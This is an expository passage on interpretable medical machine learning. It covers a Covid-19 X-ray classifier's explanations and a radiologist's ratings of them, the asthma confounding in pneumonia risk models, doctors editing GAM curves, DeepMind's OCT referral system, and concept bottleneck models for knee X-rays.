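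The "missing" rule is the strangest. Only the images of Covid-19 patients had labels for opacities, so the network learned "missing" as one of its five possible answers about an image. An X-ray that gets this answer presumably resembles the non-Covid images in the training data in some way. Such a resemblance is a poor medical reason for ruling out Covid-19, and it could come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. The textual explanations leave out steps that involve missing values. Under the printed rules, a patient ruled out at this step would get an explanation that gave only a low probability of air-space opacification as the reason and omitted the "missing" answer that decided the result.

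### What the explanations cost in accuracy

Khincha and colleagues compared their system with an end-to-end network, which goes from image to diagnosis without first identifying findings. The end-to-end network was right 98.5 per cent of the time and the two-stage system 97.3 per cent, a difference they did not consider significant. They also replaced the single decision tree with two methods that combine many trees, and accuracy stayed at 97.3 per cent. This suggests that the two-stage system was slightly less accurate because it reduced each image to a short list of findings, not because the tree was too simple.

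Accuracy makes both systems look better than they are, because only 30 of the 328 test images showed Covid-19. A program that labelled every image "not Covid-19" would have scored 91 per cent. Of the 30 patients with the disease, the end-to-end network detected 26 and the two-stage system detected 23. A difference of three patients is too small to prove that one system is worse, but a missed infection is the error a hospital would most want to avoid.

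The network that looked for opacities was less accurate than either system, choosing the right category for at most 88 per cent of images. A system can reach the right diagnosis despite a wrong finding, so its explanations can be wrong more often than its diagnoses.

### The opacification in the right upper lobe

Srinivasan and colleagues published one exchange in full. The X-ray was of low quality, the verdict was "not Covid", and the explanation gave five reasons:

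- the probability of air-space opacification is low
- the probability of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) is high
- the probability of emphysema is low
- the probability of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) is low
- the probability of fibrosis (scarring) is low

A senior radiologist replied that the explanation did not mention an air-space opacification in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid-19.

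The fault is closer to a contradiction than to the omission the radiologist describes in his reply. The explanation mentions air-space opacification but gives it a low probability, while he could see some in the image. He had checked a specific reason against the image and found that it didn't hold. If the system had only answered "not Covid", he would have known that he disagreed, but not whether it had failed to detect the opacification or had detected it and attributed it to another disease.

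The example doesn't match the printed tree, which never tests for cardiomegaly, pneumothorax or fibrosis. In the original study, the radiologist saw two kinds of textual explanation, labelled inductive and deductive, and the printed tree produced only the inductive kind. The example may be deductive, or it may come from a different version of the tree.

### Thirty ratings

The radiologist who rated the explanations for the original study was one of its co-authors. For each of 30 test images, he entered his own diagnosis on a web form before seeing the system's. He then rated the image quality, the heat maps (coloured overlays marking the regions that influenced the networks) and the textual explanations. The form never showed him the true diagnosis. Khincha and colleagues concluded that the textual explanations might be useful, but that the visual ones would first have to become clinically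 meaningful.

The 2022 paper cross-tabulates his opinion of each explanation with his opinion of the verdict. The totals are added here.

| Explanation | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Unsure about verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 5 | 4 | 30 |

He agreed with 21 of the 30 verdicts, or 70 per cent. Srinivasan and colleagues contrast his doubts with "a supposed predictive accuracy of over 99%", but the original paper reports no such accuracy. It gives 97.3 per cent for this system, which is still far above his rate of agreement.

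Part of the gap may come from the radiologist's own mistakes, since the table compares the system's answers with his and not with the true diagnoses. Covid-19 does not always show on an X-ray. In the labelled images, 44 of the 245 patients with it showed none of the listed opacities. The mix of images may also have contributed. The paper describes the sample as five images each of Covid-19, healthy lungs, tuberculosis and pneumonia, which accounts for only 20 of the 30. If Covid-19 was more common in the sample than in the test set, where the system missed 7 of 30 cases, the system would have made more mistakes on the sample too.

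The radiologist tended to dispute an explanation when he doubted the diagnosis. He disputed 4 of the 21 explanations for diagnoses he thought were correct, and all 9 for diagnoses he thought were wrong or was unsure about. This is partly appropriate, because sound reasons seldom lead to a wrong diagnosis. But he may sometimes have called an explanation "sufficient" only because he agreed with the diagnosis and saw nothing objectionable in the text.

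### Opposite readings of the same table

The 2022 paper applied its axiom that a person who refutes an explanation must have understood it. By that axiom, the 13 of 30 explanations that the radiologist disputed were intelligible to him. The paper draws no inference about the other 17.

Baskar and colleagues translated the same ratings into the tags of their protocol, which gave 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. Their definition requires a "ratify" or a "revise", so only the 17 ratifications count as evidence of understanding. The earlier paper had not counted those 17 explanations as evidence, and the ones it had counted are now excluded.

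The 2023 version of the protocol paper used an intermediate definition, which still accepted a refutation as a sign of intelligibility. Nobody seems to have published a count using that definition, but one can be derived from the tags.

| Rule | Replies that count | Intelligible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation axiom, 2022 | any dispute | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Protocol, 2023 version | ratify, refute or revise | 28 of 30 (93%) |
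| Protocol, later version | ratify or revise | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The radiologist did the same thing in all three rows, so none of the percentages measures how well he understood the system. A paper that reported one of them without its rule would mislead its readers.

The translation into tags also involved some judgement, and the published numbers don't fit either way of counting an incomplete explanation. The 2 rejections are presumably the images on which he thought the verdict wrong and the explanation incorrect. On 3 more, he thought the verdict wrong and the explanation incomplete. If an incomplete explanation counts as a disagreement, the protocol's table makes those 3 rejections too. If it counts as an agreement, the one image with a correct verdict and an incomplete explanation should have been a ratification.

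The later rule is meant to exclude people who refute an explanation they haven't followed, but it gives an odd result for the reply about the right upper lobe. That reply gives a finding, its location and its relation to the disease, and it is hard to see how anyone could write it without understanding the explanation. Baskar and colleagues use this case to illustrate their refutation axiom, under which the explanation was intelligible. Yet the session doesn't qualify under their definition, while a bare rating of "sufficient" does.

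The radiologist's written comments seem a better guide to his understanding than the tag. Identifying a particular reason and explaining what is wrong with it is strong evidence of understanding, while "incorrect" or "sufficient" alone is weak evidence. The form could also have tested his understanding when he agreed, by asking what the verdict would have been if one of the findings had been different. Only someone who had followed the explanation could answer that reliably.

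The later rule also works better in a longer conversation than in a questionnaire, because in a conversation a doctor can refute first and ratify later. The radiologist had no second round, so his 11 refutations could never have counted, however well he had understood. A measure meant to assess his understanding therefore depended on whether the system could answer him.

### Another radiologist, other objections

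Srinivasan and colleagues mention that they repeated the experiment with a second radiologist, who refuted different explanations. They take this as a sign that intelligibility depends on the recipient. They don't show the results, so readers can't tell how many explanations the second radiologist refuted or how many of those the first had also refuted.

Their interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Radiologists often disagree about what an X-ray shows, especially when the image is poor, and those who disagree would dispute different parts of an explanation even if they understood it equally well. They may also have differed over how much an explanation must mention to be complete. One person's ratings can also vary from day to day. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed several radiologists, each to rate some of the images twice and record their own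 findings before reading the explanation.

The first radiologist disputed 43 per cent of the explanations, but he reviewed only 30 images, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 61 per cent. He had also helped to write the paper, so he probably knew more about the system than a doctor meeting it on a ward would. The study is good evidence that a radiologist can find specific faults in explanations of this kind, but it doesn't reliably show how often radiologists in general would find them.

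### Where the objection went

The radiologist's objections went into a table, and Baskar and colleagues note that the study did not provide for further interaction. The developers had built the model once, and the web form was not connected to the networks or the tree. The system would therefore have classified the same X-ray the same way the next day, for the same five reasons.

A way to correct individual cases would have been fairly easy to add. The verdict depends on named findings, so the form could have let the radiologist overrule the estimate for air-space opacification and run the tree again. Under the printed rules, the verdict would then have changed to Covid-19 at the tree's first question.

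Srinivasan and colleagues point to PEIRS as proof that a tree can be given lasting corrections, case by case. But a new rule would not have fixed this fault, because the tree had received a wrong estimate of the opacification, and no later question could recover what the network had failed to detect. A PEIRS-style exception that made the verdict Covid-19 when opacification is low and the heart is enlarged would have corrected this patient's verdict, but it would also have given a false alarm for anyone with a large heart and clear lungs. The pathologists who maintained PEIRS could mostly trust the numbers their rules referred to because those were laboratory measurements, whereas the numbers in the X-ray system are themselves predictions.

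The correction had to change the network instead. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the radiologist would have to mark the area of the lung containing the opacification to give the system a counterexample. The system would then have to update its model or persuade him that he was mistaken. They don't describe how a network would make such an update, which is harder than adding a rule. One marked image has little effect on a network that has learned from hundreds or thousands of others, and if developers force it to have a large effect, they may make previously correct estimates wrong.

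A radiologist had earlier identified the findings the system should use. Khincha and colleagues called for a continuous dialogue between clinicians and the developers of such models. The radiologist could then have told a developer about the right upper lobe, though the developer would still have had to turn his remark into new training data.

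## A pneumonia risk model whose errors doctors could see and edit

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model whose faults doctors can see on a graph and remove by redrawing it. The radiologist who found a fault in the Covid-19 classifier couldn't correct it, because the fault lay inside a neural network. The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than patients without it. Researchers had first found this pattern in the 1990s, when it led them to give up the most accurate model they had.

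### The asthma rule

Pneumonia is much cheaper to treat at home than in hospital, and patients with a mild case are usually more comfortable at home. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University set out to build a model to help doctors decide whom to admit. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of them died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

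One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that finds if-then rules in data. As Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, the project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1 per cent among the patients the model called low-risk. When missed deaths and false alarms counted as equally bad, the program was right about 90 per cent of the test patients, but only because it called nearly everybody low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the researchers counted a missed death as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45 per cent, but the doctors could use only this version, because just 15 of the 1,521 patients it called low-risk died.

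Caruana and colleagues report in their 2015 paper that the rule learner also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, the opposite of what doctors would expect. They explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients overall. This is confounding by treatment. Asthma affected the treatment and the treatment affected survival, but the program had no data on the treatment, so it attributed the benefit to asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

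The project's neural network had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix the asthma error, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see that weight and change it.

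The pattern is well established, because the 2015 model found it again in the same data. The explanation is less certain. Caruana and colleagues give no figures on intensive care, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) suggests earlier and more intensive care only as a possible reason. Because the data covered only people in hospital, another possible explanation is that doctors admitted patients with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, so the asthma group contained more mild cases. Under either explanation, using the rule to decide whom to admit would be dangerous.

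The researchers probably gave up less accuracy than the usual account implies. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On a second pneumonia dataset, which counted serious complications as well as deaths, they report 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. But *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) shows that the same logistic regression method scored 0.83 when trained on only half as many patients, so something went wrong with the larger set, possibly in how the method selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the original 14,199 patients, the error rates of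 all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The rules were also harder to read than the asthma example suggests. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained 90 to 427 rules, and when rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program used a weighted vote.

### Reading a generalized additive model

A generalized additive model (GAM) works like logistic regression, except that each feature can have a curve instead of a single weight. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also includes some pairs of features. For pneumonia the formula is:

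log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. On the right, *β*₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone, and *x*ⱼ is the patient's value for one feature, such as age. The shape function *f*ⱼ is that feature's curve, which gives the points to add to the score at each value. The last sum adds points for particular combinations of two features.

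An algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can follow both gradual and sudden changes in the data. It fits the single features first, then looks for pairs of features that account for some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model as 56 graphs.

The doctor reads a graph by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the matching points on the vertical axis. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so points above zero raise the risk and points below zero lower it. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. Pairs of variables appear as coloured grids. The grid for age and cancer shows that risk is highest for the youngest patients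 among those with cancer, but rises with age among those without it.

Some graphs reflect how the data were recorded more than they reflect the disease. No patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so a doctor who doesn't know this could mistake the flat curve over that range for a finding. The database coded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero for heart rate.

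Caruana and colleagues used the same split into training and test patients as the 1990s project and obtained these results:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the two readable models at the bottom did at least as well as the unreadable tree methods. The table doesn't include the neural network, but elsewhere the paper reports that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would make it roughly as accurate as GA2M. So with GA2M, the researchers of the 1990s would not have had to choose between accuracy and readability on this dataset.

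### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a 45-year-old woman with asthma arrives with pneumonia. Her score starts at −2.20, which corresponds to an average risk of about 10 per cent. The other points below are invented. Her other features add no points.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.25 |
| Asthma | −0.50 |
| Breathing rate 30 per minute | +0.20 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.30 |
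| Age and breathing rate together | −0.05 |
| Total | −3.10 |

The doctor, or more likely the computer, converts the total into a probability using *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−total)). Here *e*^3.10 is about 22.2, so *p* is 1 / 23.2, or 4.3 per cent. A hospital that treats patients at home when their risk is below 5 per cent would send her home.

If the doctor deletes the asthma term, the total becomes −2.60 and the risk 6.9 per cent, so the model recommends admission. If the doctor believes that asthma is dangerous and sets the term to +0.50 instead, the total is −2.10 and the risk 10.9 per cent. Unlike a neural network, this model has a single number for asthma that the doctor can change, and changing it alters no other term. The doctor can therefore work out the effect on any patient in advance.

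Deleting the asthma term and reversing it both seem reasonable, but reversing it gives this woman a predicted risk more than 50% higher than deleting it does. We can't tell from the data which edit is right, because they don't include what happens to such patients at home.

### What physicians changed

Caruana and colleagues proposed these edits in 2015 but offered doctors no tool for making them. Wang and colleagues, including Caruana, later built one called GAM Changer, which displays a model's curves in a web browser. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, straighten it, level it, delete its effect or make it rise throughout. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for the affected patients, and which other features those patients tend to share. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons in the program's edit history.

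Srinivasan and colleagues had doubted that anyone who didn't know a system's internal workings could change its parameters. In GAM Changer, a doctor can change a model's parameters by dragging a curve, and only needs to understand the graph.

Two physicians on the research team used it, one for a pneumonia model trained on the same 14,199 patients and the other for a model of sepsis in children. Their main edits were:

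| Model | Pattern in the curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Risk drops sharply after age 100 | Raised it to the level of slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia | Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Drew a straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers risk | Deleted the effect |
| Sepsis | Risk peaks at about 96°F | Drew a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Sepsis | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Levelled the dip |
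| Sepsis | Risk falls at the lowest breathing rates and blood pressures | Kept it at the higher level |

A machine-learning researcher made the pneumonia edits in the program after discussing each one with the physician and two colleagues on a video call. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit for people over age 100 affected 28, disproportionately women, and produced two extra false alarms.

The sepsis model was trained on the records of 26,564 children, and this time the physician made the edits. The model predicted whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, so its curves partly reflected the doctors' behaviour, a problem that hospital sepsis alerts share. The dip in predicted risk at 103–104°F may have appeared because doctors waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down, and a child treated later would have counted as untreated. The physician worried that the dip would make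 such children look healthier than they were.

The physician also decided against drawing a straight line through the higher breathing rates. It would have looked tidier, but it would have removed a plateau in a range that is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a chest infection, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The physician instead chose the tool that removes dips with the smallest possible change. A program without medical knowledge would be unlikely to make that distinction. The edits to blood pressure depended more on priorities. Most of the very low readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician kept the predicted risk high because she or he preferred false alarms to missed cases.

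### When other features carry the same effect

Deleting asthma from the model may not remove the problem, because asthma is related to other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. The other curves stay the same if nobody retrains the model. But if developers remove asthma from the data and train again, those curves can change to make up for it, as Caruana and colleagues acknowledge.

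Suppose the woman in the example also wheezes, which originally added nothing to her score. After retraining without asthma, wheezing might be worth −0.40, because many of the patients who wheeze are the ones who received intensive care. Her total would be −3.00 and her risk 4.7 per cent. The model would send her home again, but it would no longer contain an asthma term for a doctor to object to.

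It is therefore safer to train the model with the suspect feature and delete its term afterwards. The asthma term can absorb some of the effect of treatment during training, and deleting the term removes that part. Some of the effect may still remain, since the algorithm may have divided it among several features. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. They recommended further investigation before anyone edited those terms. GAM Changer helps with this by listing features that are common among the affected patients, though it can't determine which of them carry the effect of treatment.

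### When the doctor is wrong

An edit replaces a pattern in the data with someone's opinion, which may be mistaken. The pneumonia data provide a mild example of mistaken judgment. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful, such as ages 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues trained GA2M on these ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

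Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. Five of them thought one surprising stretch of a curve made sense, but two of those five flattened it anyway, for different reasons. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues reply that the program shows the effects of each edit and lets users undo it, but they concede that this won't stop a careless or malicious user. They call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

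That reply seems partly fair, because a doctor's mistake in GAM Changer at least leaves a record, unlike a pattern in an unreadable model. PEIRS shared the weakness of accepting whatever its expert decided, but its pathologists wrote each rule in response to a particular patient. Someone who redraws a curve in GAM Changer changes the predictions for every patient on that part of it, most of whom the editor has never seen.

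The physicians limited the damage by mostly making edits that raised the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call several of these edits conservative, which is reasonable for sepsis, where a missed case can kill, but less clearly so for pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems, and that treating low-risk patients at home is safer and cheaper. An edit that sends more 100-year-olds to hospital could harm some of them. Some people who reach that age may also be unusually resilient, in which case the original curve was partly right.

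### A correct answer to a different question

Calling the asthma pattern an error is slightly misleading, because patients with asthma in these hospitals did die less often. A model that predicted this was accurate for anyone who would receive the same care. The company that collected the data wanted it mainly for comparing hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, and the asthma term probably belongs in a model used for that purpose.

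A doctor deciding on admission needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. To infer this from the risk of death in hospital, Cooper and colleagues had to assume in their 1997 study that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption probably fails for patients with asthma. Deleting the asthma term from the model prevents the worst consequence, but it doesn't supply the missing information about patients at home. The edited model gives people with asthma the same risk as otherwise similar patients, and Wang and colleagues accept that the true risk may be higher.

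Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether the edit was an improvement. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that keeps the asthma pattern will tend to score slightly better than one without it, and an editor who relied on the score would put the dangerous term back.

The second pneumonia dataset included people treated at home, but the difficulty remained. The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues compared where the neural network would have treated 686 test patients with where doctors had treated them. The network would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3 per cent) died or had another serious outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, also with five such outcomes (1.8 per cent). The network appears at least as safe and would have admitted fewer patients, but at least 114 of its 394 had actually been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would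 have done at home. Cooper and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would answer the question directly, but the 1997 study rejects this as unethical because some very ill people would be sent home. It suggests randomising the doctors instead, so that only some have the model's advice. Those doctors would still be free to overrule it.

### What a curve can't show

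Caruana and colleagues say that their curves show correlations. The age curve jumps at about 67, and they suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor. It jumps again at about 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or perhaps by chance. The graph can't show which explanation is right. The physician later smoothed the second jump. This made the model safer for patients just under 87 if the jump was due to chance, but it may also have hidden a real difference in care that the hospitals ought to know about.

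The same limitation affects which faults doctors notice. They questioned the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew. If differences in treatment had instead made a dangerous condition look twice as dangerous as it is, the term would still have raised the predicted risk, as doctors expected, and probably nobody would have objected. Even surprising terms can escape attention, as the apparent benefits of chronic lung disease and chest pain did in the 1990s.

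A readable model also becomes harder to check as it grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second GA2M, for readmission to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable method. They explained individual predictions by listing the terms that contributed most, such as one patient's 19 hospital stays in the past year. A doctor can check such a list, but could not realistically look through 4,000 graphs for another error like the asthma rule.

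A partial reply is that a curve can prompt the right investigation even if it can't provide the answer. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) uses GAMs in this way to study the thresholds at which doctors begin treatment. The tree-based method suits this purpose because it can show sudden jumps that smoother models miss. Such research tries to explain the influence of treatment on the curve, which was a fault to be removed in the pneumonia model.

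### Whether editing has helped patients

No published study seems to have shown that an edited model of this kind improved patients' care. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model and that they planned to follow its performance over time, but they reported no results for patients. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) involved clinicians in inspecting a related model, which predicts who will return to intensive care within three days, but they did not test its effect on patients. The 2025 work on thresholds lists the ability to edit as one advantage of GAMs, but its subject is treatment practice.

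The trial proposed in 1997 would still be a good test. It could compare deaths, complications and admissions between doctors who have an edited pneumonia model and doctors who have none. It would not isolate the benefit of the asthma edit, because that would require giving some doctors the version that recommends sending patients with asthma home. For a smaller edit, such as smoothing the jump at 86, a hospital might justify comparing the two versions directly, but the trial would have to be very large because so few patients would receive different advice.

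## Eye scans and knee X-rays: models that pass through named findings

Doctors could check the pneumonia model because its 46 inputs were named features, such as age and asthma. An image model's inputs are a huge number of brightness values, and a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each. Developers can avoid this problem with a two-stage design like that of the Covid-19 classifier, which estimated findings from the image and then ran a decision tree on them. Two better-known systems, for eye scans and knee X-rays, use a neural network instead of the tree.

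### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional scan of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye hospitals use these scans to decide how soon a patient with failing sight must see a specialist. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends how soon that should be. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind developed it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

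A map network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include normal layers of the retina, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. A referral network receives only the finished map. It estimates the probability of each of several diseases, then recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only, based on the most urgent disease it detects.

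The two networks needed different labels. For the map network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand on 877 scans. They outlined only about three representative slices of the 128 in each scan, which took about as much work as outlining 21 complete scans. The referral network learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. Its labels came from an automated search of the hospital's notes and from ophthalmologists and optometrists who reviewed the scans.

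De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients, using the patients' later records to determine the right referral. The system was wrong for 5.5 per cent of them, but it never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral. Eight experts at Moorfields judged the same scans. The two best, both retina specialists, were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 per cent, not significantly different from the system, which did significantly better than the other six. Doctors in a clinic would also have a photograph of the retina and some clinical notes. With these, five of the eight experts roughly matched the system, which had only the scan.

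The map didn't make the system measurably less accurate. A network the researchers trained to go straight from scan to referral had the same error rate of 5.5 per cent.

Clinicians supplied a goal as well as labels. They assigned penalty points to each kind of wrong referral according to the harm it could do. The system's average penalty was lower than any expert's, and the developers then adjusted its decisions to lower the penalty further.

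### What an ophthalmologist can check

The system comes with a viewer that shows the recommendation, the disease probabilities and the volume of each tissue. An ophthalmologist can go through the scan slice by slice with the map beside it. If the map shows fluid where she sees only a shadow, she knows the recommendation may rest on a mistake. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that clinicians could discard the recommendation when a poor image has produced an obviously faulty map.

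She can also see where the map is uncertain. The system contains five separately trained copies of the map network. Each produces its own map, and the maps differ where the image is ambiguous. PEIRS gave its pathologists no comparable warning. Ambiguity is common in this work. Even with all the information, the eight experts agreed on only 63.5 per cent of cases.

The referral network is much harder to check. If the map looks right but the disease probabilities are surprising, the ophthalmologist can't tell whether they reflect the amount of fluid, its position or some pattern in the healthy layers that no textbook mentions.

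De Fauw and colleagues describe ways to inspect the map but no way to correct it. In principle, the referral network should be able to process a corrected map, since it takes a map as its input. The map also allows only one label per point, so it discards finer details of the tissue. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the design may not suit diseases whose diagnosis depends on those details.

### A new scanner

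The split helped the researchers see why the system did worse on scans from another manufacturer's machine, where the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent on 116 patients. The tissues looked different on the new scans, and the maps contained retinal layers that did not exist. The map network's five copies also disagreed strongly with one another.

Ophthalmologists outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new machine, and the developers retrained the map network on these and the original 877. They did not retrain the referral network, because a given disease still produced the same arrangement of tissues. The error rate fell to 3.4 per cent, or 4 of the 116 patients. Five retina specialists who also had the clinical notes made two to four errors each on the same patients. On 61 scans from a third manufacturer, retraining with only six outlined scans cut the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 per cent.

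This was a lasting correction of the kind the Covid-19 classifier needed. But it required a development team and 527 outlined slices, so an ophthalmologist who noticed one bad map during a clinic could not have made the correction herself.

All these results come from stored scans, and the researchers excluded scans with severe faults. They named a randomised trial as the next step.

### Ten findings in a knee

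A tissue map still contains a label for every point in the scan. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the middle layer to a short list of numbers, one for each named finding. Their model grades osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, from knee X-rays. In their notation, the prediction is

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the X-ray, *g* is a network that estimates the findings from it, and *f* is a smaller network that calculates the grade, *ŷ*, from those estimates. The model is called a "bottleneck" because *f* receives no information about the X-ray except those estimates.

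The ten findings are:

- bone spurs at four places (the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone)
- sclerosis, or hardened bone, at the same four places
- narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee

Radiologists use findings like these to assign the grade, so the task suits the design unusually well. The researchers dropped eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because the data had too few examples of them to learn from.

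They had 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 people, and they trained the two networks in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the findings that radiologists recorded. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its estimates, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

error in the grade + *λ* × error in the findings

where *λ* determines how much the findings matter. The table compares these models with a standard network that has no named findings. Grades run from 0 to 3, and the error is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the correct grade that gives large mistakes extra weight. The last column is for a similar model that identifies 200 species of bird from features such as wing colour.

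| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named findings did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays and may have improved it slightly. The sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the data, did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On bird images, using named features made the model less accurate however the researchers trained it.

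The estimated findings were good on average but often wrong for a particular knee. They were typically off by about half a standard deviation, or half the usual spread between knees, so a radiologist would have a lot to correct.

### Correcting one knee

Suppose a model uses only three findings and adds them up with fixed weights. The numbers here are invented, and the real *f* is a small neural network, in which the effect of one finding can depend on the others. The model estimates a bone spur of size 2, but the radiologist sees that the spur is a fault in the image. She changes the estimate to 0, and the computer recalculates the grade.

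| Finding | Weight | Estimate | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spur | 0.4 | 2.0, corrected to 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Starting value | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grade | | | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Rounded to the nearest whole number, the grade falls from 2 to 1. She could also make the same change without believing it is correct, to test whether the grade depends on the spur. She doesn't need to know how the networks work in either case. The change corrects only this case, because it alters neither *g* nor *f*.

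### Corrections that no doctor made

In the published experiment, Koh and colleagues used a program instead of a radiologist to correct the model's estimates. The program replaced them with the findings already recorded in the dataset, starting with the most useful, in a fixed order worked out on separate data. Replacing two findings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The model's predictions improve when it receives true findings, so by the performance axiom those findings are intelligible to it. This doesn't show that a radiologist would supply them, because she would have to notice which estimates were wrong, find time to change them and enter the correct values herself. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the recorded findings came from a single reader, but they say only careful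 human studies could establish this.

The dataset may also have made the corrections look more useful than they were. Except for joint-space narrowing, radiologists recorded the findings only for people whose arthritis reached a certain grade in either knee at any visit. The researchers entered zeros for everyone else. When the program "corrected" a bone spur to zero, the zero sometimes came from the person's low grades rather than a reading of the bone, so it could have revealed part of the answer.

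Most later medical studies have also simulated the doctor, and the gains have varied widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced only the wrong findings in cancer images. The AUC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper calls this workflow idealised because it assumes somebody already knows which findings are wrong. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* replaced every finding on images of skin lesions, and accuracy improved on all its datasets.

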